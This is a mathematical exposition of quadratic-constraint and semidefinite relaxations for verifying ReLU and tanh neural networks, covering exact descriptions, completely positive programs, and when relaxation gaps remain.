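$$M_D = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac12(I+D) \end{bmatrix}^\top M \begin{bmatrix} D \\ \tfrac12(I+D) \end{bmatrix}.$$

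For inputs with this on-off pattern, $t$ can be any nonnegative vector. A matrix is copositive if its quadratic form is nonnegative on all such vectors. So ReLU satisfies the constraint given by $M$ exactly when $M_D$ is copositive for all $2^n$ patterns $D$. For one neuron and $M = \begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{bmatrix}$, the two conditions are $a + 2b + c \ge 0$ when the neuron is on and $a \ge 0$ when it is off.

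The complete set determines ReLU "up to sign", and a few of its members are enough to show this. It contains the equalities $y_i(y_i - z_i) = 0$. It also contains the product of any two of the $2n$ quantities

$$y_1, \dots, y_n, \quad y_1 - z_1, \dots, y_n - z_n,$$

because ReLU makes all of them nonnegative. Now take any pair $(z,y)$ that satisfies these constraints. No two of the quantities can have opposite signs, so either all are at least zero or all are at most zero. In the first case, $y_i \ge 0$, $y_i \ge z_i$ and $y_i(y_i - z_i) = 0$ for every neuron, which is the exact ReLU description. In the second, the inequalities are reversed and $y = \min(0,z)$.

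Vahedi Noori and colleagues state that ReLU and the flipped ReLU are the only functions that satisfy the whole set of constraints when there are two or more neurons and each output depends only on its own input. With one neuron, the functions $y = 0$ and $y = z$ also satisfy it, because each matches ReLU on one side of zero and the flipped ReLU on the other.

The remaining members of the complete set exclude no further points, so they can reduce only relaxation error. They are also hard to use, because the number of conditions doubles with each neuron. Even testing whether one matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) works with a smaller class and leaves the complete one to future work. Khalife and colleagues apply a tractable subset to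 small blocks of neurons. If the program allows a constant, imposing $y_i \ge 0$ and $y_i \ge z_i$ on every neuron removes the sign ambiguity.

### Input sets

$v_Q$ equals $v^*$ only if the description of the input set is also exact. The constraints used for boxes are exact, and so is the single quadratic inequality that defines an ellipsoid.

A polytope, the set of points with $Hx \le h$, is less straightforward. Fazlyab and colleagues describe it by multiplying pairs of its inequalities:

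$$(h - Hx)_i\,(h - Hx)_j \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

This brings back the sign ambiguity, because the products are also nonnegative when $x$ violates every inequality at once. For example, the quadrant $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \ge 0$ becomes $x_1x_2 \ge 0$, which admits $(-1,-1)$. The description is exact if no point violates all the inequalities at once, which is true of every bounded polytope with a nonempty interior. Including the linear inequalities themselves makes the description exact for any polytope.

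### Why tanh and sigmoid are different

A semialgebraic set is one defined by finitely many polynomial equalities and inequalities. The graph of tanh is not semialgebraic, so no finite list of polynomial constraints, whether quadratic or of higher degree, can describe it exactly.

Suppose a finite list of polynomial constraints described the graph of $y = \tanh z$ exactly. Then at least one nonzero polynomial $P$ in the list would vanish along the whole graph. Otherwise the list would contain no equalities, and each inequality would be strict on the graph except at isolated points, because $\tanh$ is analytic. All the inequalities would then be strict at some point of the graph, so they would also hold slightly above and below it, where $y \ne \tanh z$, and the description would not be exact.

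But no nonzero polynomial vanishes along the graph. Suppose $P(z, \tanh z) = 0$ for all $z$. Since $1 - \tanh z$ is never zero, we can divide any factors of $1-y$ out of $P$, after which $P(z,1)$ is a nonzero polynomial in $z$. Now write

$$P(z, \tanh z) = P(z, 1) - (1 - \tanh z)\, R(z, \tanh z),$$

where $R$ is another polynomial. As $z$ grows, $1 - \tanh z$ shrinks like $2e^{-2z}$, while $R$ grows no faster than a power of $z$. The last term therefore tends to zero. The term $P(z,1)$ does not: it tends either to a nonzero constant or to infinity. So the left-hand side cannot be zero for large $z$.

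The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$, so quadratic constraints can't describe it exactly if they can't describe tanh exactly. Restricting the input to a bounded interval doesn't help, because an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. Auxiliary variables don't help either, because eliminating variables from a semialgebraic set leaves a semialgebraic set, by the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem.

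The result depends on the list of constraints being finite. Any point $(a,b)$ off the curve is the center of some disc that misses the curve, and the quadratic constraint $(z-a)^2 + (y-b)^2 \ge r^2$ excludes the inside of that disc. Infinitely many such constraints can exclude every point off the curve. On a bounded region, finitely many can exclude every point beyond a chosen distance from the curve, so for a given network the abstraction error can be made arbitrarily small. This method is not practical, because a lifted matrix can often satisfy such constraints just by having larger diagonal entries, in which case $v_Q$ falls but $v_S$ barely changes.

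Another option is to change the activation function. Detailleur and colleagues propose a smooth function similar to softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, with the exact description

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y-z) = c,$$

where $c > 0$. These are the ReLU constraints with $c$ in place of zero, and they give $y = z/2 + \sqrt{c + z^2/4}$. Their substitute for tanh is $y = kz/\sqrt{1+k^2z^2}$, whose description, $zy \ge 0$ and $y^2(1+k^2z^2) = k^2z^2$, has degree four. An auxiliary variable $p = zy$ reduces it to quadratics: $p \ge 0$ and $y^2 + k^2p^2 = k^2z^2$. This removes abstraction error for networks that use the new functions, but it doesn't do so for an existing tanh network.

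### Sectors and slope limits

For existing networks, the simplest approximate description is a sector, the region between two lines through a point. The constraint

$$(y - \alpha z)(y - \beta z) \le 0$$

keeps $y$ between $\alpha z$ and $\beta z$. For tanh, the slopes are $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and it is common to add the bound $1 - y^2 \ge 0$. For the sigmoid, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, give the sector

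$$(y - \tfrac12)(\tfrac14 z + \tfrac12 - y) \ge 0$$

and call it very conservative. At $z = 4$, it allows any output from $0.5$ to $1.5$, while the sigmoid's value is about $0.98$.

A sector allows only one output where its two lines cross, and it widens away from that point. Intersecting several sectors with different crossing points therefore gives a closer fit. Fazlyab and colleagues use three sectors for tanh. Newton and Papachristodoulou use two for the sigmoid, placed to capture the change in curvature at its center. This doubles the number of inequalities.

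Bounds on a neuron's input can also narrow its sector. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the lower slope for tanh rises from zero to the smaller of $\tanh(l)/l$ and $\tanh(u)/u$. For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, this is about $0.76$. At $z = 0.5$, the allowed outputs then run from $0.38$ to $0.5$, instead of from $0$ to $0.5$; the true value is $0.46$. The input bounds usually come from interval arithmetic, applied layer by layer. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) computes bounds this way and uses the resulting sectors for a tanh controller. Loose bounds in early layers widen the sectors in later ones, so the abstraction error depends on how tight the bounds are, whereas an exact ReLU description needs no input bounds.

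Slope limits compare two neurons that use the same activation function. If the slope of the function always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

$$\bigl(y_i - y_j - \alpha(z_i - z_j)\bigr)\bigl(y_i - y_j - \beta(z_i - z_j)\bigr) \le 0.$$

The slope limits are $0$ and $1$ for tanh, and $0$ and $1/4$ for the sigmoid. When $z_i = z_j$, the slope constraint on neurons $i$ and $j$ forces $y_i = y_j$, which separate sector constraints do not. Slope constraints can therefore exclude false points and reduce abstraction error for tanh, but they are redundant for a ReLU network that is already described exactly. A network with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of neurons, and Newton and Papachristodoulou leave these constraints out because there are so many and they link distant layers.

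### Constraints generated from samples

Khalife and colleagues search for quadratics that fit the curve closely over a bounded range instead of deriving them from general properties such as slope. A quadratic in two variables has six coefficients:

$$q(z,y) = c_1z^2 + c_2y^2 + c_3zy + c_4z + c_5y + c_6.$$

They divide the range into overlapping pieces and find one or more candidate constraints for each. They fit each candidate to sample points on its piece of the curve, further samples from the whole curve, and points off the curve that the constraint should exclude. A convex quadratic program chooses the coefficients so that $q \ge \gamma$ at the points on the curve and $q \le -\gamma$ at the points off it, for a fixed margin $\gamma > 0$. Much like a soft-margin classifier, the program penalizes large coefficients and allows some violations of these inequalities but penalizes them.

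A candidate that is positive at thousands of samples could still be negative somewhere between them, so each one needs a proof. Since tanh is not a polynomial, they first replace it on each subinterval with a polynomial $p$ and a proven error bound $\varepsilon$. The true curve then lies inside the strip $|y - p(z)| \le \varepsilon$, which has polynomial constraints $g_j(z,y) \ge 0$. Next they look for polynomials $\sigma_j$ such that

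$$q - \sum_j \sigma_j\, g_j$$

and all the $\sigma_j$ are sums of squares. If they find them, $q$ is nonnegative on the whole strip and hence on the curve. This is the S-procedure again, with polynomials as multipliers.

For tanh between $-20$ and $20$, they generated candidates on four pieces of the left half and obtained the rest by symmetry. The proofs used ten subintervals, approximating tanh by a constant on the two tails and by polynomials of degree seven on the eight inner ones. The final description has nine constraints: eight from samples, plus the bound $1 - y^2 \ge 0$. It applies only if every neuron's input stays within the range, which they checked with interval arithmetic. The description gave narrower output intervals than the generic sector and bound constraints on every network architecture they tested, but with nine multipliers per neuron instead of two, the semidefinite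 programs took longer to solve.

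## Why can a gap remain when the description is exact?

Although quadratic constraints can describe every neuron exactly, the certified bound can still be higher than the true worst case, even with a single ReLU neuron. This happens because the certificate uses a weighted sum of the constraints, which also allows mixtures of points that satisfy them only on average.

### One neuron, described exactly

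Take the neuron $y = \max(0,x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $3$ again, this time with an exact description:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y(y-x) = 0, \qquad (x+1)(3-x) \ge 0.$$

The objective to maximize is $y - \tfrac34 x$. For negative $x$ it equals $-\tfrac34 x$, which is largest at $x=-1$. For positive $x$ it equals $\tfrac14 x$, which is largest at $x=3$. Both endpoints give $3/4$, so $v^* = 3/4$. Because the description is exact, $v_Q = 3/4$ as well.

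The certified bound is $7/8$. This identity proves it:

$$\tfrac78 - \left(y - \tfrac34 x\right) = \tfrac12\, y(x-y) + \tfrac18\,(x+1)(3-x) + \tfrac12\left(y - \tfrac{x}{2} - 1\right)^2.$$

No other multipliers prove a smaller bound, because the lifted program has a feasible solution with value $7/8$. Its entries are $G[x] = \tfrac12$, $G[y] = \tfrac54$, $G[x^2] = 4$ and $G[xy] = G[y^2] = \tfrac52$. They satisfy the lifted ReLU constraints, since $G[y]$ is larger than both $0$ and $G[x]$, and $G[y^2] = G[xy]$, and the lifted box constraint, since $3 + 2G[x] - G[x^2] = 0$. The objective is $\tfrac54 - \tfrac38 = \tfrac78$. The gap of $1/8$ is therefore entirely relaxation error.

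To see where it comes from, split the matrix into two points:

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac54 \\ \tfrac12 & 4 & \tfrac52 \\ \tfrac54 & \tfrac52 & \tfrac52 \end{bmatrix} = \tfrac58 \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix}^\top + \tfrac38 \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \\ \tfrac52 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \\ \tfrac52 \end{bmatrix}^\top.$$

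The inputs $-1$ and $3$ both lie in the allowed range, but the neuron outputs $0$ and $3$ there, not $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac52$. The expression $y(y-x)$ equals $\tfrac34$ at the first point and $-\tfrac54$ at the second. With weights $\tfrac58$ and $\tfrac38$, these values average to zero, so the ReLU equality holds only on average.

A matrix of rank two has many such splits. $G$ is also a mixture of $(2,2)$ with weight $\tfrac58$ and $(-2,0)$ with weight $\tfrac38$. Both are correct ReLU evaluations, but $-2$ is outside the range, so in this split the box constraint holds only on average. No split can satisfy all four constraints at every point. If one did, $G$ would be a mixture of true network values, and its objective could not exceed $3/4$.

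The objective contains $x$ itself, but this is not an artificial feature. Consider the two-neuron network

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) - \tfrac34 \max(0, x+1).$$

For $x$ between $-1$ and $3$, the second neuron outputs $x+1$, so $f(x) = y - \tfrac34x - \tfrac34$ and its true maximum is $0$. With three constraints per neuron, the best certified bound is $1/8$, so the certificate cannot prove that the output stays below $0.1$.

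### Adding constraints and multiplying them

Quadratic constraints on ReLU cannot close this gap if they are valid for every real input. The quadratic in any such constraint is nonnegative at $(2,2)$ and $(-2,0)$, so the weighted average of its values there is also nonnegative, and $G$ satisfies its lifted form. The gap therefore remains even with the complete set that Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterize and all valid quadratic constraints with linear or constant terms, which their set leaves out.

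Better constraints on the range do not help either. By the S-lemma, any quadratic in $x$ that is nonnegative between $-1$ and $3$ is a nonnegative multiple of $(x+1)(3-x)$ plus a quadratic that is never negative. Both parts have nonnegative averages under $G$. So a certificate that adds activation and range constraints, but never multiplies them together, still gives a bound of $7/8$ even if it uses every valid quadratic of both kinds.

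A constraint that uses both kinds at once does close the gap. Within the range, $y$ is at most $3$, and $y - x$ is at most $1$ because it equals $-x$ when $x$ is negative and $0$ otherwise. Hence

$$(1 - y + x)(3 - y) \ge 0$$

is a redundant constraint. It equals $1$ at $(2,2)$ and $-3$ at $(-2,0)$, so its average under $G$ is $-\tfrac12$, which excludes $G$. The new certificate needs only two terms:

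$$\tfrac34 - \left(y - \tfrac34 x\right) = \tfrac14\,(1-y+x)(3-y) + \tfrac14\, y(x-y).$$

When $y(y-x)=0$, the product $(1-y+x)(3-y)$ simplifies to $3 + 3x - 4y$. The redundant constraint is therefore equivalent to $y \le \tfrac34(x+1)$, the upper edge of the triangle that linear-programming verifiers use. The triangle program gives the exact answer for this neuron, $3/4$, but the basic semidefinite program does not.

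Multiplying two of the original inequalities also works. The product of $y - x \ge 0$, which comes from the activation, and $x + 1 \ge 0$, which comes from the range, gives

$$\tfrac34 - \left(y - \tfrac34 x\right) = \tfrac12\,(y-x)(x+1) + \tfrac1{16}\,(x+1)(3-x) + y(x-y) + \left(y - \tfrac34x - \tfrac34\right)^2.$$

### An exact convex program

In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling, Azizan and Pavone give a convex program with no relaxation error for any feedforward ReLU network. They split each neuron's input $z$ into a positive part $p = \max(0,z)$ and a negative part $n = \max(0,-z)$. Then $z = p - n$, the neuron's output is $p$, and the ReLU constraints become

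$$p \ge 0, \qquad n \ge 0, \qquad pn = 0.$$

They split the network's inputs in the same way. Each linear inequality on the inputs becomes an equation with a slack variable, a nonnegative variable equal to the difference between the inequality's two sides. For the single neuron above, the slacks are $s_1 = x+1$ and $s_2 = 3-x$.

Now collect all the positive parts, negative parts and slacks in one vector $w \ge 0$. It has to satisfy linear equations $a_i^\top w = b_i$, which cover the input set and the layers, and the products $p_jn_j = 0$. Lifting gives the completely positive program:

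$$\begin{aligned} \max_G\ \ & c^\top G[w] \\ \text{subject to}\ \ & a_i^\top G[w] = b_i, \quad a_i^\top G[ww^\top]\, a_i = b_i^2 \ \text{ for all } i, \\ & G[p_jn_j] = 0 \ \text{ for all } j, \quad G[1] = 1, \quad G \text{ completely positive.} \end{aligned}$$

A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum $\sum_k g_kg_k^\top$ in which every vector $g_k$ has only nonnegative entries. Every linear equation appears in both its original and squared forms. Brown and colleagues show that leaving out any of the constraints would misrepresent the network.

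Exactness follows from a general theorem that Burer proved in 2009. The theorem requires bounded variables, which a bounded input set guarantees. We can also see directly why the program is exact by looking at the factors $g_k$ one at a time.

Dividing each factor whose first entry is positive by that entry gives a vector $(1, w_k)$. The squares of the first entries add up to $G[1] = 1$, so $G[w]$ is the average of the points $w_k$ weighted by these squares. Factors whose first entry is zero contribute nothing to $G[w]$, so they don't affect the objective.

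Under the paired equations, the numbers $a_i^\top w_k$ average $b_i$, and their squares average at most $b_i^2$. The variance of $a_i^\top w_k$ over $k$ is therefore zero, so every $w_k$ satisfies $a_i^\top w_k = b_i$.

The average of $p_jn_j$ over the points is zero. No point has a negative entry, so no term in this average is negative, and every term must be zero. Each $w_k$ therefore satisfies the layer equations, has $p_jn_j=0$ for every neuron, and has nonnegative slacks, which put its input in the allowed set. This makes each $w_k$ a valid evaluation of the network. The objective is then an average of true network outputs, so it cannot exceed $v^*$. Every true evaluation $w$ also gives an allowed matrix of rank one, so the optimum is exactly $v^*$.

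The matrix $G$ from the one-neuron example fails this test. The point $(3, \tfrac52)$ in its first split has $n = y - x = -\tfrac12$, and the point $(-2, 0)$ in its second split has $s_1 = x+1 = -1$.

### What the weaker cones lose

Optimizing over completely positive matrices is intractable, so practical methods use a larger set. All the sets here are cones, meaning they contain every nonnegative multiple of their members.

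The largest cone is the cone of positive semidefinite matrices. These are also sums $\sum_k g_kg_k^\top$, but the factors can have negative entries. The variance argument does not depend on the signs, so every factor still satisfies the layer equations. (In the lifted program of 2018, this holds automatically because $Wx$ is substituted for the neuron inputs, which have no variables of their own.) However, the argument about products fails because positive and negative values of $p_jn_j$ can cancel, as they do at $(-1,\tfrac12)$ and $(3,\tfrac52)$. We can require $G[w] \ge 0$, but that constrains only the average of the factors.

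The doubly nonnegative relaxation also requires every entry of $G$ to be nonnegative. The average of every product of two variables in $w$ must then be nonnegative, including products of an activation variable and a range variable. In the one-neuron example, the average of $n s_1 = (y-x)(x+1)$ under $G$ is $-\tfrac34$, so the relaxation excludes this matrix. The last certificate above shows that the relaxation's bound for the neuron is exactly $3/4$. Brown and colleagues prove that the relaxation already implies the lifted form of every product of two of the program's linear inequalities, so adding these products does not tighten it.

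| Requirement on $G$ | Linear equations | Signs and input limits | ReLU products $p_jn_j=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely positive | Hold for every factor | Hold for every factor | Hold for every factor |
| Doubly nonnegative | Hold for every factor | Hold on average, as do their pairwise products | Hold on average |
| Positive semidefinite, with $G[w] \ge 0$ | Hold for every factor | Hold on average | Hold on average |

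Doubly nonnegative matrices with up to four rows are all completely positive, but larger ones need not be. In one five-row counterexample, the variables sit at the corners of a pentagon, and the matrix has $1$ on the diagonal, $0.6$ for each pair of neighbors and $0$ for every other pair. Its smallest eigenvalue is about $0.03$, so it is doubly nonnegative.

Suppose the matrix were a sum of terms $vv^\top$, where each factor $v$ has nonnegative entries. The matrix is zero for every pair of pentagon corners that are not neighbors, so no factor could be nonzero at both corners of such a pair. Any three corners include such a pair, so each factor would have at most two nonzero entries, at neighboring corners. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so the matrix's five neighbor entries would add up to at most half the diagonal's total, or $2.5$. They add up to $3$,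 so no such factors exist, even though every entry of the matrix is nonnegative.

The choice of cone can also be described in terms of multipliers. *Copositive relaxation beats Lagrangian dual bounds in quadratically and linearly constrained QPs* (Bomze, 2013) requires the leftover quadratic $s$ to be nonnegative only when all the variables are. The matrix of $s$ then only has to be copositive, not positive semidefinite, so the bound cannot get worse. The doubly nonnegative relaxation corresponds to a leftover matrix $P + N$, where $P$ is positive semidefinite and $N$ has no negative entries. The last one-neuron certificate has this form, with its square in $P$ and its terms $\tfrac12\, n s_1$ and $\tfrac1{16}\, s_1s_2$ in $N$.

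### Where the hardness goes

ReLU verification is NP-complete, and rewriting it as a convex program does not change that. The completely positive program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and every local optimum is global, so all the difficulty comes from the cone. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

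They compare this with mixed-integer programming, which is also exact but where the difficulty lies in the branching, and which offers no intermediate approximations. The completely positive cone does have a sequence of approximations, due to Parrilo. These are nested cones that shrink toward it, and a semidefinite program can optimize over each one. The first is the doubly nonnegative cone, and later ones need much larger programs. For a program with the same linear constraints, a smaller cone can only lower the bound:

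$$v^* \ \le\ \text{doubly nonnegative bound} \ \le\ \text{positive semidefinite bound}.$$

In experiments on small networks, the doubly nonnegative bound was often exact.

### Zhang's geometric picture

For some problems, the ordinary semidefinite relaxation is already exact. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, looks for conditions under which this happens. He uses the constraints of the 2018 program for a different problem, which is to find the smallest change to a starting input $\hat x$ that brings the last hidden layer's output within a distance $\rho$ of a target $\hat z$.

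$$L^* = \min_x \|x - \hat x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f(x) - \hat z\| \le \rho.$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the values of the last hidden layer. The relaxation gives a lower bound on $L^*$, and the relaxation error is how far this bound is below $L^*$.

In the argument, each variable corresponds to a vector, and the entries of $G$ are the inner products of these vectors. A fixed unit vector $e$ represents the constant $1$, and the value of a variable is its vector's component along $e$. The matrix has rank one exactly when all the vectors lie along $e$. If any vector has a component orthogonal to $e$, the relaxation is using a matrix that no single network evaluation produces.

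For one neuron with input vector $x$ and output vector $y$, the constraint $y(y-x) \le 0$ becomes $\|y\|^2 \le y^\top x$, which places $y$ in a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $x$. The other two constraints, $e^\top y \ge 0$ and $e^\top y \ge e^\top x$, cut off the lower part of the ball and leave a cap. If $x$ lies along $e$, the cap is a single point, the correct ReLU output. Otherwise the cap contains more than one point, and the maximum of $e^\top y$ over it is $\tfrac12(e^\top x + \|x\|)$.

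In the one-neuron example, $e^\top x = \tfrac12$ but $\|x\| = \sqrt{G[x^2]} = 2$, so the top of the cap is at $\tfrac54$, which is the value of $G[y]$.

In Zhang's problem, the cap must come within $\rho$ of the target $\hat z e$. In the cases that matter here, this means

$$\left\|\hat z e - \tfrac{x}{2}\right\| - \left\|\tfrac{x}{2}\right\| \le \rho.$$

The left side is half the difference between the distances from $x$ to two fixed points, $2\hat z e$ and the origin. The boundary of the region is therefore a hyperboloid, and the relaxation minimizes the distance from $\hat x e$ to a point in this region. If the nearest point is the tip of the hyperboloid, it lies along $e$ and the relaxation is exact. If $\hat x$ is far below the target, a point on the side of the hyperboloid is nearer than the tip, and the relaxation is loose.

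### Exactness with one hidden layer

For a single neuron, Zhang proves that the relaxation is tight if and only if

$$\rho \ge |\hat z| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho < \frac{\hat z}{1 - \min\{0, \hat x/\hat z\}}.$$

With $\hat z = 1$ and a negative starting input $\hat x$, the relaxation is loose for $\rho$ from $1/(1+|\hat x|)$ up to $1$. For example, if $\hat x = -1$ and $\rho = \tfrac34$, the neuron's output must reach $\tfrac14$, so the input must move from $-1$ to $\tfrac14$, a distance of $1.25$. The relaxation's lower bound on this distance is only $\sqrt{21}/4 \approx 1.15$.

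His result for a whole hidden layer, $f(x) = \max(0, Wx)$, is a sufficient condition. The relaxation is tight if the starting input already meets the target, which makes $L^* = 0$. It is also tight if

$$\rho < \frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)} \quad \text{and} \quad \|W\hat x - \hat z\|_\infty < \frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\, \|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest target value. The matrix $WW^\top$ must be invertible, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs.

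These assumptions, which Zhang calls mild, restrict the problem considerably. Since $\rho$ is smaller than every target value, any input that meets the target switches every neuron on. The network is therefore linear on all such inputs, and the original problem is already convex. The theorem shows that the relaxation introduces no gap in this easy case, but it gives little information about inputs for which some neurons are on and others are off.

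Zhang's result also does not cover the usual robustness problem of finding the smallest change that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong class. That problem is the limit of the one Zhang studies as $\rho$ goes to infinity and the target moves away with it. He reports that the relaxation is generally loose in that limit, even with one hidden layer.

His definition of "tight" is stricter than zero relaxation error because it requires the solution to be unique and have rank one. For example, the objective $y - \tfrac34x$ reaches its maximum at both $x=-1$ and $x=3$, so even an exact relaxation has rank-two solutions that mix these inputs. Brown and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers whose worst case occurs at all four corners of a square. The doubly nonnegative relaxation gave the right value to within solver accuracy, and its solution was made of four nonnegative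 factors, one for each corner.

Other exactness results concern certificates with a fixed input set. Azuma and colleagues point out that Zhang's approach does not carry over to DeepSDP, which includes an input set and a limit on the output. They give conditions under which DeepSDP is exact for a single neuron, for one layer with an ellipsoid of inputs, and for one layer with a box of inputs and a diagonal weight matrix. In the diagonal case, each neuron has its own input, so the problem separates into single neurons and requires no constraints that couple pairs of neurons.

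The single-neuron result bounds only the output $y$, from above or below, so it does not apply to $y - \tfrac34x$. One step of the proof also assumes a zero bias and an input interval whose center is not negative. Some condition on the interval is necessary. For example, let $x$ range from $-5$ to $1$, so the true maximum of $y$ is $1$. Consider a mixture of the ReLU pairs $(2,2)$ and $(-2,0)$ with weights $\tfrac9{16}$ and $\tfrac7{16}$. The average of $(x+5)(1-x)$ is $-\tfrac{63}{16} + \tfrac{63}{16} = 0$, so the mixture satisfies every lifted constraint, but its average output is $\tfrac98$, which exceeds the true maximum.

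The center of the input set matters for other objectives too. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that a semidefinite relaxation of one ReLU layer is exact over a Euclidean ball centered at zero, for objectives that are linear in the layer's inputs and outputs. In the one-neuron example, the relaxation error for $y - \tfrac34x$ likewise disappears if $x$ ranges from $-2$ to $2$ instead of from $-1$ to $3$.

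Stronger certificates are exact in more cases. DeepSDP uses numbers as multipliers, but a certificate can also use polynomials, with sums of squares for inequalities and arbitrary polynomials for equalities. A certificate has order $\omega$ if every term has degree at most $2\omega$, and order 1 is the ordinary S-procedure. Over a bounded set, under a standard technical condition, the bound converges to $v^*$ as the order increases, but the semidefinite programs grow rapidly.

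Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that order 2 is enough for certain sparse layers. A neuron is undecided if the input box allows it to be either on or off. Each undecided neuron may share inputs with at most one other, and the two must depend on their shared inputs through a single common combination. Each neuron's remaining inputs must also be able to switch it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. The proof also requires a condition on the objective. The result does not cover a fully connected layer with two or more undecided neurons, because those neurons have no inputs of their own.

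### Why deeper networks usually have a gap

Zhang explains the effect of depth with the network $\max(0, \max(0, x))$. The second ReLU's input is never negative, so it changes nothing, and $L^*$ is the same as for a single neuron. The relaxation does change, because the second ReLU has its own vector and its own cap.

Let $y$ be the vector for the first ReLU's output, at an angle $\theta$ to $e$, and let $\hat x$ be negative. For a fixed $y$, the nearest allowed input vector is at a distance

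$$\|y\| + |\hat x| \cos\theta$$

from $\hat x e$. Tilting $y$ makes the second term smaller, so the relaxation is exact only if tilting increases $\|y\|$ enough to compensate. With one layer, $y$ must lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ around the target, and its length grows quickly as it moves around the ball away from the axis. With two layers, only the second ReLU's vector must lie in that ball. The vector $y$ can be anywhere in the larger region bounded by a hyperboloid, where it can tilt with a much smaller increase in length.

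For $\hat z = 1$ and $\rho < 1$, the relaxation of this distance minimization is tight for one layer exactly when $|\hat x| < (1-\rho)/\rho$, and for two layers exactly when $|\hat x| \le (1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. At $\hat x = -1$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the true distance is $1.6$. The one-layer relaxation gives $1.6$, but the two-layer relaxation gives only about $1.43$, even though both networks compute the same function.

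This argument shows how a second layer can cause a gap, but it does not prove that every deeper network has one. If the starting input already meets the target, for example, the relaxation is tight at any depth. Zhang's experiments on handwritten digits suggest that other exceptions are rare. He solved 1,000 instances for each setting and counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. For a convolutional network, he reports rank-one solutions in 100 percent of instances with one layer and 0 percent with two or more.

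## Which error does each way of tightening a certificate reduce?

The usual way to tighten a certificate is to add constraints. Which error a new constraint reduces depends on whether the existing constraints already imply it.

### The redundancy rule

Add a valid constraint $q \ge 0$ to a description. The certified bound $v_S$ cannot rise, because every old certificate still works with a multiplier of zero on $q$. The effect on the two errors depends on the described set:

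- If every described point already satisfies $q \ge 0$, the described set stays the same, and so does $v_Q$. Any fall in $v_S$ is therefore a fall in relaxation error.
- If some described point violates $q \ge 0$, the set shrinks. Abstraction error then falls or stays the same. Relaxation error can move either way, because $v_Q$ may fall by more than $v_S$ does.

If the quadratic constraints describe a ReLU network exactly, every point that satisfies them is a true network value, so it also satisfies any other valid constraint. Adding valid constraints can therefore reduce only relaxation error.

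Dümbgen and colleagues explain that redundant constraints help because they typically restore structure that lifting loses. For example, if the variables are $(1, \theta, \theta^2, \theta^3)$, the lifted matrix contains $\theta^3$ twice, as $1 \cdot \theta^3$ and as $\theta \cdot \theta^2$. After we drop the rank condition, these two entries can differ unless a constraint makes them equal.

The earlier network with two identical neurons shows how a better description can add relaxation error. Both neurons receive the same $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the objective $y_1 - y_2$ is always zero. Start with the box and the sector constraints $y_i(x - y_i) \ge 0$. They allow $x = 1$, $y_1 = 1$, $y_2 = 0$, so $v_Q$ is at least 1. The identity

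$$1 - (y_1 - y_2) = y_1(x-y_1) + y_2(x-y_2) + \tfrac12(1-x^2) + \left(y_1 - \tfrac x2 - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(y_2 - \tfrac x2 + \tfrac12\right)^2$$

certifies the bound 1, so $v_Q = v_S = 1$ and the whole gap is abstraction error.

Now add $y_i \ge 0$ and $y_i \ge x$, which make the description exact. $v_Q$ falls to 0, but $v_S$ falls only to $\tfrac12$, with the certificate

$$\tfrac12 - (y_1 - y_2) = \tfrac12 y_2 + \tfrac12 (y_2 - x) + y_1(x-y_1) + \tfrac14(1-x^2) + \left(y_1 - \tfrac x2 - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

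No certificate gives a better bound than $\tfrac12$, because an equal mixture of the points $(x, y_1, y_2) = (1,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$ satisfies every lifted constraint and has an average objective of $\tfrac12$. The new constraints removed an abstraction error of 1 and introduced a relaxation error of $\tfrac12$.

### The ablation test

We can also use the rule in reverse. Delete some redundant constraints from a program, solve it again, and call the new bound $v_S^-$. Since $v_Q$ is the same for both programs and is at most $v_S$,

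$$v_S^- - v_Q \ \ge\ v_S^- - v_S.$$

The left side is the relaxation error of the reduced program. We can compute the right side by solving two semidefinite programs, which gives a lower bound on this error without solving the nonconvex problem. The test gives no information about the relaxation error of the full program, and a difference of zero is inconclusive because both programs may be equally loose.

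The remaining constraints must imply every deleted constraint. For example, the pair $x+1 \ge 0$ and $3-x \ge 0$ implies the product $(x+1)(3-x) \ge 0$, and the product implies the pair. We can delete either the pair or the product, but deleting both removes the box constraint $-1 \le x \le 3$. To guard against solver error, the test can take the value of any feasible lifted matrix for the reduced program and subtract any valid certified bound for the full program.

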